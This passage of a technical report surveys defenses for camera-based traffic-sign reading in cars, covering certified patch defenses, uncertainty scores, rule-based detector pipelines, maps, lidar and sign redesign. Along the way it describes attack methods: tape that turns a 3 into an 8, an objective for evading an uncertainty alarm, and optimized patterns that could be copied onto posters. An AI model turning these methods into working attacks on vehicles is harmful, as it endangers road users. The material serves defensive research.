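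With the example camera, the 1-by-2-meter poster that Nesti's group tested on a street covers less than 1% of the image beyond about 21 meters and less than 0.5% beyond about 30 meters. At closer range, it would exceed the limits in the table even if the strips fitted its shape.

A certificate for a clean test image has another weakness on the road, where the system doesn't know whether a patch is present. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier recovery-type masking methods can never certify an image once a patch has changed the classifier's answer. Its method tests combinations of up to four masks and can certify some of these images. With patches 16 pixels wide on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it did so with 35.1% accuracy, while PatchCURE, an earlier defense, certified none.

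MRCert works on image classifiers, so it could protect a sign classifier but not a segmentation network. If the images have the usual width of 224 pixels, a 16-pixel patch corresponds to a sticker about 4 centimeters wide on a 60-centimeter sign. The proof assumes one patch, so it doesn't cover the sets of stickers used in the RP2 trials. Applying the many combinations of masks also takes time. With 14 masks, there are 1,470 combinations of one to four masks.

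Masking also can't certify every clean image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) points out that masking-based detection, including Demasked Smoothing, fails on "inconsistent" samples, where masking changes the network's prediction.

### Running times and physical tests

The measurements for the certified segmentation methods come from desktop or data-center processors, not car hardware. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h while the computer processes one image.

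| Method | Processor | Time per image | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with 100 copies, full resolution | One RTX 2080 Ti | 93 s | 1.3 km |
| Masking, detection | Five V100s | 3.6 s | 50 m |
| Masking, recovery | Five V100s | 2.2 s | 30 m |
| Lipschitz network | One A100 | 0.1 s | 1.4 m |

Only the Lipschitz network comes close to the speed a car needs. Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training but doesn't slow the finished network, so a manufacturer could use it without installing a faster processor in the car.

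All these results come from image files. In principle, a patch certificate also applies to a printed pattern, because it covers anything that appears within the permitted area. It no longer holds if the pattern also changes the image outside that area. For example, a bright digital billboard might cause glare across the lens or make the camera shorten its exposure, which would alter every pixel.

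### Training text recognizers to rely less on vocabulary

Wan and colleagues tried the two remedies described earlier, random strings and mutual learning, on text recognizers with different decoders. The last two columns give accuracy on the five benchmarks that supplied the vocabulary and on words outside that vocabulary.

| Decoder | Training text | Five benchmarks | Words outside the vocabulary |
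|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Words | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| Attention | Half random strings | 81.8% | 80.1% |
| Attention | Only random strings | 68.5% | 73.3% |
| Attention with mutual learning | Words | 85.8% | 77.6% |
| Attention with mutual learning | Half random strings | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| CTC | Words | 77.8% | 73.6% |
| CTC | Half random strings | 69.8% | 74.3% |
| Segmentation | Words | 79.7% | 78.8% |
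| Segmentation | Half random strings | 76.9% | 80.6% |
| Segmentation with mutual learning | Words | 82.3% | 80.0% |

Even on unfamiliar words, the attention decoder did better after training on a mixture of real words and random strings (80.1% read correctly) than on random strings alone (73.3%), perhaps because new words share letter sequences with known ones. Training on random strings raised the CTC decoder's accuracy on unfamiliar words by only 0.7 points and lowered its accuracy on the benchmarks by 8.

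The segmentation decoder comes closest to reading from the image alone. In mutual learning, it reduces the attention decoder's bias toward familiar words and becomes more accurate itself. Adding random strings to mutual learning raised accuracy by another 3.1 points on unfamiliar words but lowered it by 3.8 on the benchmarks. A car would need to run only one of the two decoders.

A developer could apply the same idea to speed signs by training on all two-digit numbers equally often, so that the recognizer would learn no preference for 30 over 80. This would not help with tape that makes a 3 look like an 8, because the tape changes the digit's shape. Wan and colleagues tested words, so the benefit for speed limits is unknown.

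### Recognizing unfamiliar input

If a network can't read an altered sign correctly, the car would benefit from knowing that the reading is doubtful. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the network's output:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where the sum runs over all classes c

Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.80, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.11. The software could reject any reading whose entropy is above a chosen threshold. But networks are often confident about unfamiliar images, so low entropy is weak evidence that the answer is right.

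Houben and colleagues describe several alternatives. Developers can adjust the network's confidence afterwards or train it to give low probabilities on images from outside its task. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, tends to reconstruct unfamiliar images poorly, so a large reconstruction error can serve as a warning. For object detection, one system uses a second network to classify each detected object as normal or anomalous, an approach that could also work on cropped images of signs. When their survey was published in 2021, researchers had proposed few such methods for segmentation.

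Uncertainty scores can also improve later training. In active learning, developers run the network on unlabeled recordings and have people label the images with the highest uncertainty scores. This could find snow-covered signs among millions of ordinary frames, but it would miss signs the network misreads with high confidence.

An attacker who knows about the score can include it in the objective:

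maximize L(x + δ, y) − β S(x + δ)

Here S is the warning score, and β sets how strongly the search penalizes raising it. The optimizer then searches for a wrong answer that also looks normal. An entropy check is especially easy to evade because a confidently wrong answer has low entropy.

Defenses that try to remove the perturbation before segmentation have a similar problem. Croce and colleagues note that researchers had tested such filters only against limited attacks, and that stronger attacks had defeated similar filters for image classifiers. Rossolini's group built an alarm for segmentation that did better, since the patches that evaded it mostly did little harm, but the group had no proof that a better patch couldn't evade the alarm and still do serious harm.

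Demasked Smoothing's detection mode has a proof for the pixels it certifies, and the proof holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the method. But this mode raises false alarms on a fifth of correctly labeled pixels, so a car couldn't brake or discard a sign at every alarm.

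## Checks around the network: rules, memory, maps and sign design

A driving system can check its reading of a sign against information from outside the current image, such as the standard shape of a stop sign, what the camera recorded a second earlier or the speed limit stored in a map. Each check relies on an expectation, so it can override a correct reading as well as fix a wrong one.

### Detectors that vote through rules

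Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, start with an ordinary sign classifier and add separate detectors for a sign's border and content. Two kinds of weighted rule connect the detectors to the final answer. A permissive rule, such as "an octagon means a stop sign", adds support for "stop" when the detector finds an octagon. A preventative rule, such as "a stop sign must be an octagon", takes support away when the detector finds none. For a single sign type, the votes add up to

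log odds of "stop" = b + w(2s − 1) + Σ w(i) s(i) − Σ w(j)(1 − s(j))

Here s is 1 if the main classifier outputs "stop sign" and 0 otherwise, and w is its weight. The first sum covers the permissive detectors and the second covers the preventative ones. Each detector has its own output and weight. The constant b accounts for how common stop signs are. The table uses illustrative weights of 2 for the classifier and 3 for each of two octagon detectors, one permissive and one preventative, with b = 0.

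| Scene | Classifier | Octagon found | Log odds | Probability of "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | stop | yes | 2 + 3 = 5 | 99% |
| Stop sign with stickers | other | yes | −2 + 3 = 1 | 73% |
| Speed sign altered to pass as a stop sign | stop | no | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% |
| Clean speed sign | other | no | −2 − 3 = −5 | 1% |

All four answers are right, but the two altered signs have middling probabilities because their votes conflicted. The software could use that conflict to delay a decision or warn the driver. A digits-only mask discards such evidence of a problem, as it did with the B in the altered 35.

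The same rule can also make the system reject a real stop sign. If snow covers the sign's edge, the classifier may still output "stop" while the detectors find no octagon, giving the same votes as in the third row.

### Results with 12 types of sign

The pipeline uses 19 networks to cover 12 sign types from the German benchmark GTSRB. Before the border detectors run, the software removes everything except the border, so stickers in the middle of the sign shouldn't affect those detectors. For the content detectors, it keeps only the outlines of the digits or symbols.

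| Test | Classifier alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 stop signs, unaltered | 100% | 100% |
| The same 40 with stickers | 5% | 87.5% |
| All 12 types, unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Computed noise, limit of 8/255 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Computed noise, limit of 32/255 | 3.6% | 26.1% |
| Simulated fog | 76.2% | 78.1% |
| Changed contrast | 57.6% | 72.4% |

The rules helped a lot on stickered signs, although 35 correct answers out of 40 are compatible with a true rate from about 73% to 96%. They helped little in fog, possibly because fog obscures a sign's border and content together.

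The sticker test favored the rules in several ways. The researchers pasted the RP2 stickers onto image files instead of photographing printed ones. Every image showed a stop sign, so the test couldn't measure how often the octagon rule would cause something else to be classified as one. A classifier trained against small optimized patches also read 90% of the stickered signs correctly without rules, and all of them with rules.

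In the white-box tests, Gürel and colleagues computed the changes against the main classifier only, because parts of the pipeline don't supply the gradients that such attacks need. In other tests, they attacked a substitute network trained to copy the whole pipeline's outputs. They didn't attack the border detectors directly in either set of tests. The edge patches of Ji and colleagues, which alter only the rim of a sign, would be a natural way to do that.

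The weights also depend on an assumption about how common attacks are. On clean images the main classifier is almost always right, so ordinary training would give it nearly all the weight. To prevent this, the researchers flipped its answers at random in some training examples. They assumed a different balance of clean and attacked images for stickers, noise and weather, but a car needs one setting for all conditions. When they assumed an equal balance, the rules still improved accuracy consistently across 46 attacks and corruptions.

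### Why more rules may not help

Gürel and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches 100% as the number of detectors grows. In a simplified case, the main classifier is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, and both kinds of image are equally common. With n detectors for each kind of rule, accuracy is at least

1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is how often a rule intervenes when it should and ε how often it intervenes when it shouldn't. With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, this guarantees 99.9% for ten detectors of each kind but only 51% for one.

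The proof assumes that the detectors make errors independently. On a road, they all depend on the same image, so glare or dirt can affect many of them at once. A sign also has few features to check, and the pipeline had only one rule of each kind per sign type.

Shape rules offer even less protection for speed limit signs. The German signs for 20, 50 and 120 share the same round red border, so a border detector can confirm that a sign is a speed limit, but only the digit reader can tell which one. If tape makes a 3 look like an 8, the classifier and the digit reader may make the same mistake, and no shape rule will catch it. The stop sign result is therefore weak evidence that these checks would catch a 35 altered to look like an 85.

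### Later systems and stricter rules

Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, use probabilities in place of yes-or-no votes. In their example, an altered speed sign leads the classifier to give "stop" a probability of 0.9, while the octagon detector gives "octagon" a probability of zero. A rule with weight w changes the probability of "stop" to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1e^w)

The probability is 77% for a weight of 1, 31% for 3 and 6% for 5, and it approaches zero as the weight grows. The rule then becomes a mask that no classifier output can override. A car with such a rule would reject every stop sign in Japan, where stop signs are triangular.

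Related systems differ mainly in how they do the calculation. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (2020) uses a Markov logic network, which attaches weights to logical sentences. Kang and colleagues point out that the computation needed for an exact result in such networks grows exponentially with the number of detectors. Twenty yes-or-no detectors can give about a million combinations of answers. *CARE* (2022) approximates the calculation, which is faster but introduces some error. *COLEP* arranges it as a circuit of sums and products that gives the exact result in one pass.

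People have to write the rules for these systems, but *Explainable and Trustworthy Traffic Sign Detection for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a program that learns rules from examples. It turns a sign's color, shape, text and digits into logical facts, then searches for rules that account for the labels. An engineer can read these rules, which is hardly possible with a network's weights. The rules can still be too narrow. If every stop sign in the examples is bright red, the program might learn to require that color and reject a faded sign.

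A car can also be programmed to reject speed limits that the country doesn't use. Auto Express mentioned this option after the British audit in which cars displayed such limits. If the first digit of a 30 changed, this rule would reject 10, 80 and 90 but accept 20, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The car would also need to know which country it is in. Just across the border from Northern Ireland, 100 km/h is a normal limit, and a car still applying UK limits would reject a correct reading.

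If the software rejects a number and substitutes the nearest legal limit, the result looks plausible and hides the conflict, as a mask does. Showing no limit until the next clear view at least lets the driver know that the reading is uncertain.

### Requiring agreement over time

A system can require several matching detections before it accepts a sign. This makes it less likely to accept a false sign but makes a real one easier to hide. Suppose, for illustration, that a car has five chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and that an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding each time, independently of the others, whether it hides a real sign or creates a false one.

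| Detections required | Real sign missed | False sign accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.03% | 67.2% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.7% | 26.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 26.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 67.2% | 0.03% |

Spatial memorization, in which one detection is enough, corresponds to the first row. Changing the number of detections required reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the system needs better detections or more independent chances to detect the sign. Tape on a digit looks much the same at every chance, so even a unanimous vote can be wrong.

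The best row depends on the sign. A speed limit starts at the sign, so software that sets the speed from it can wait for the closest and clearest views and use a strict rule. A car has to brake well before it reaches a stop sign, so a rule that accepts the sign early suits it better.

The software also needs a way to discard a false sign. In the memory tests by Wang and colleagues, cars retained a sign for a minute after the researchers hid it, though the place where it had stood was presumably in view. Failing to detect a sign in a clear view is evidence that it isn't there. If the detector finds real signs in 90% of clear views, one clear view without a detection reduces the odds that the sign exists to about a tenth of what they were. Odds of 99 to 1 would fall to about 10 to 1, and a second independent view without a detection would reduce them to about even.

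Making the car forget signs it can no longer detect would clear an image that had flashed on a billboard, but it would weaken the protection against patterns that hide real signs. With permanent memory, a pattern that hides a sign only at close range fails if the car has already detected the sign from farther away. If the car can forget, the same pattern could erase a stop sign from memory. A passing truck could do so too, unless the software recognized that the truck was blocking the view.

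### What maps, lidar and other vehicles can confirm

Other sources of information help most when they don't make the same errors as the camera.

| Source | What it can confirm | What it can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| Map | The limit when someone last surveyed the road | Whether the limit has changed since then |
| Lidar | A plate of the right size and shape is there | Which number is printed on it |
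| Readings from other cars | Other cameras gave the same result | Whether their networks share an error |
| Speed of nearby traffic | 85 mph is implausible on this street | Whether the limit is 30 or 50 |

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. If its beams are 0.1 degrees apart, they are about 9 centimeters apart at 50 meters, so roughly seven fit across a 60-centimeter sign. That may be enough to find a flat plate on a pole, but far too few to read digits. A lidar check could therefore reject a stop sign projected onto a wall, or one shown on a billboard much larger than a sign. It would miss black tape on a real sign, and a printed fake of the right size would pass. Requiring every sign to appear as a separate plate would also reject real speed limits shown as part of a large electronic board.

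Cars with the same camera and network can make the same mistake, so agreement among them is weak evidence that a reading is correct. If a hundred of them pass a 35 sign altered with tape, all may report 85, and a shared map would then store the error. Cars with different systems would be a better check. The speed of human drivers is also useful because it doesn't depend on the network, but drivers often exceed the limit, so a system that followed them would learn typical speeds rather than the legal limit.

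The weight given to a map should depend on its age and on the road. Suppose, again for illustration, that 2% of limits change each year and half of those changes are to 30. The map says 50, and the camera's image favors 30 by 20 to 1. If s is the probability that the limit has changed since the survey, the prior odds for 50 over 30 are (1 − s) / (0.5s).

| Situation | s | Prior odds for 50 | Result after the camera reading |
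|---|---|---|---|
| Map six months old | 1% | 198 to 1 | 50, by 10 to 1 |
| Map five years old | 9.5% | 19 to 1 | 30, by 1.05 to 1 |
| Roadworks detected | 50% | 2 to 1 | 30, by 10 to 1 |

A recent map should get more weight because it is more likely to be right, but the extra weight also makes it more likely to override the first new sign on a road. A clear, close view can favor 30 by far more than 20 to 1, and 30 would then win in every row. The system can reduce the map's weight in roadworks only if it first recognizes cones, barriers or temporary signs.

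The European rule for intelligent speed assistance gives the number on a real sign priority over all other information. This works well for roadworks, but it does not allow a map to override a sign altered with tape to read 85. One possible compromise is to accept a camera reading below the map's limit but require more evidence for one above it. This would handle both a temporary 30 and a false 85. However, because it favors lower limits, it would also accept a false 5 on a fast road and delay the return to normal speed after roadworks.

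A map also helps less where it has gaps, as with the Tesla's errors on country roads in the British audit. Map data is probably worst in the places where a driver most needs the camera to be accurate.

### When to ask the driver

If the checks disagree, the system can decline to choose and ask the driver. Whether it should depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Suppose the candidates are 35 and 85 mph, and let p be the probability that 85 is correct. The expected costs are

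- obey 85: (1 − p) × H
- obey 35: p × L
- ask the driver: A

where H is the cost of obeying a limit that is too high, L the cost of obeying one that is too low, and A the cost of asking. With illustrative costs of H = 1,000, L = 20 and A = 5, the best choice changes with p as follows.

| Probability that 85 is correct | Obey 85 | Obey 35 | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 990 | 0.2 | 5 | Obey 35 |
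| 56% | 440 | 11.2 | 5 | Ask |
| 98% | 20 | 19.6 | 5 | Ask |
| 99.9% | 1 | 20 | 5 | Obey 85 |

The system should obey 35 when p, the probability of 85, is below A/L (25%), obey 85 when p is above 1 − A/H (99.5%), and ask when p is between the two. In the earlier example with the digits-only mask, p was 56%, so a system that picked the more probable reading would obey 85, with an expected loss nearly 90 times that of asking.

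If the penalty for asking exceeds HL/(H + L), or 19.6 here, the system should never ask, and should obey 85 only if p exceeds 98%. The penalty may well be that high, because the driver may have missed the sign, and the sign may be behind the car by the time the question appears. Showing the stored picture of the sign could help. Frequent questions also do lasting harm if they lead drivers to turn speed assistance off, because those drivers lose its benefits on every later trip. Thatcham's chief driver-assistance engineer told Auto Express that drivers already turn it off because it is wrong so often. A driverless car needs a different third option, such as keeping to a moderate speed until the next sign.

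Reading a limit as too low isn't always the safer error. On a motorway, braking for a false 5 km/h sign could cause a rear-end collision. If L were 1,000 instead of 20, the system should obey the low reading only if the chance of error is below 0.5%.

The rule also depends on p being accurate. If an alteration leads the network to output 85 with 99.9% confidence, a car following the rule will obey that reading. Confidence adjusted to be accurate on ordinary images may still be wrong on altered ones.

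Conformal prediction, the method that *COLEP* builds on, gives a set of possible labels. The software scores each label by adding the probabilities of all labels ranked above it to a random fraction of its own probability. It keeps the labels that score below a threshold, chosen so that, say, 90% of the correct labels in a separate set of labeled images fall below it. Suppose a network reading a speed limit sign gives 80 a probability of 0.55, 30 a probability of 0.40 and 50 a probability of 0.05, and the random fraction is one half. The scores are 0.275, 0.75 and 0.975. With a threshold of 0.9, the set contains both 80 and 30, which would be a reason to seek confirmation.

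Under ordinary conditions, such sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average. This guarantee holds only if the road images resemble the labeled ones, and under attack they don't. Kang and colleagues prove a lower bound on this rate that still holds under attack, as long as the total change to the image stays within a limit. They report a much higher guaranteed rate than earlier methods, including on German traffic signs. As with other guarantees of this type, a strip of tape can exceed the limit.

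### Changing the sign

Road authorities could also make signs harder to misread. On an electronic sign whose digits consist of seven bars, lighting one extra bar turns a 5 into a 6, a 3 into a 9 or a 0 into an 8. If the digits differed in more places, turning one into another would take a larger alteration. Giving each speed limit its own pattern of notches around the rim could help more, because a border detector could then check the number. It can't do this on German signs, where all speed limits share the same red ring. Someone who altered the digit would also have to alter the notches to match, and the system could flag any mismatch.

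Another possibility is to design a pattern that networks recognize easily. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, reverse the objective of an adversarial patch. Their program changes the pattern to lower the network's loss for the correct label:

minimize E[L(f(x + δ), y)]

Here x is an image of the object, δ the pattern, f the network and y the correct label. The program varies the pattern's position, size and angle during optimization, as the makers of adversarial patches do. On a large collection of photographs, a patch covering 5% of the image raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 simulated corruptions, none of which the program had used to design the patch.

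The researchers also printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four household objects and photographed the objects with a phone in different poses. The share of poses in which a classifier recognized the object rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 22% to 44% for an eggnog container, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 67% to 83% for a model plane. These percentages are consistent with 18 poses per object, so the sample was probably small. In simulated bad weather, a drone landed faster and more reliably on a pad with an optimized pattern.

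Salman and colleagues did not test road signs, which are harder. The pattern must leave the sign readable for people and help the network tell 30 from 80, a finer distinction than between a toy car and a coffee pot. The method also needs access to a network or a close substitute, but the cars on a road use many different closed systems, and a pattern that helps one might not help another.

A successful pattern would also be easy to misuse. If a few square centimeters of print make a network much more likely to detect a stop sign, anyone can copy them onto a poster. The pattern then works as an appearing attack, because it affects the network's output more than the rest of the sign does.

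Machine-readable codes have a similar weakness, since a copied code is as readable as the original. A digital signature covering the speed limit and the sign's location could expose a code that someone had invented or moved. Codes are also readable only at short range. The smallest standard QR code has 21 squares on each side. With two pixels per square and the example camera used earlier, a code as wide as a 60-centimeter sign becomes readable at about 31 meters, or 2.3 seconds before the car passes it at 50 km/h. A 15-centimeter code in the sign's corner becomes readable at 8 meters, just over half a second before the car passes. Salman and colleagues note that AprilTags, printed markers common in robotics, also have short detection ranges and lose accuracy at some viewing angles. The car's software must also know to look for such markers, whereas an optimized pattern is meant to work with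 an existing network.

A radio message could give the speed limit without the car having to read a sign, and it would work in snow, in glare and behind a truck. The European rule already allows signals from road infrastructure as a source for the limit. But authorities would have to equip the roads, and cars would need receivers. Until both were widespread, printed signs would have to remain, and a sign and a radio message could give different limits.

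A broadcast can also become outdated, like a map, such as when a crew finishes its roadworks and leaves the transmitter on. An expiry time on each message would limit the damage. Cars would also have to check a signature to reject messages from anyone but the road authority. The signing key would need strong protection, because a stolen key could produce false limits on many roads at once, while a strip of tape alters only one sign.
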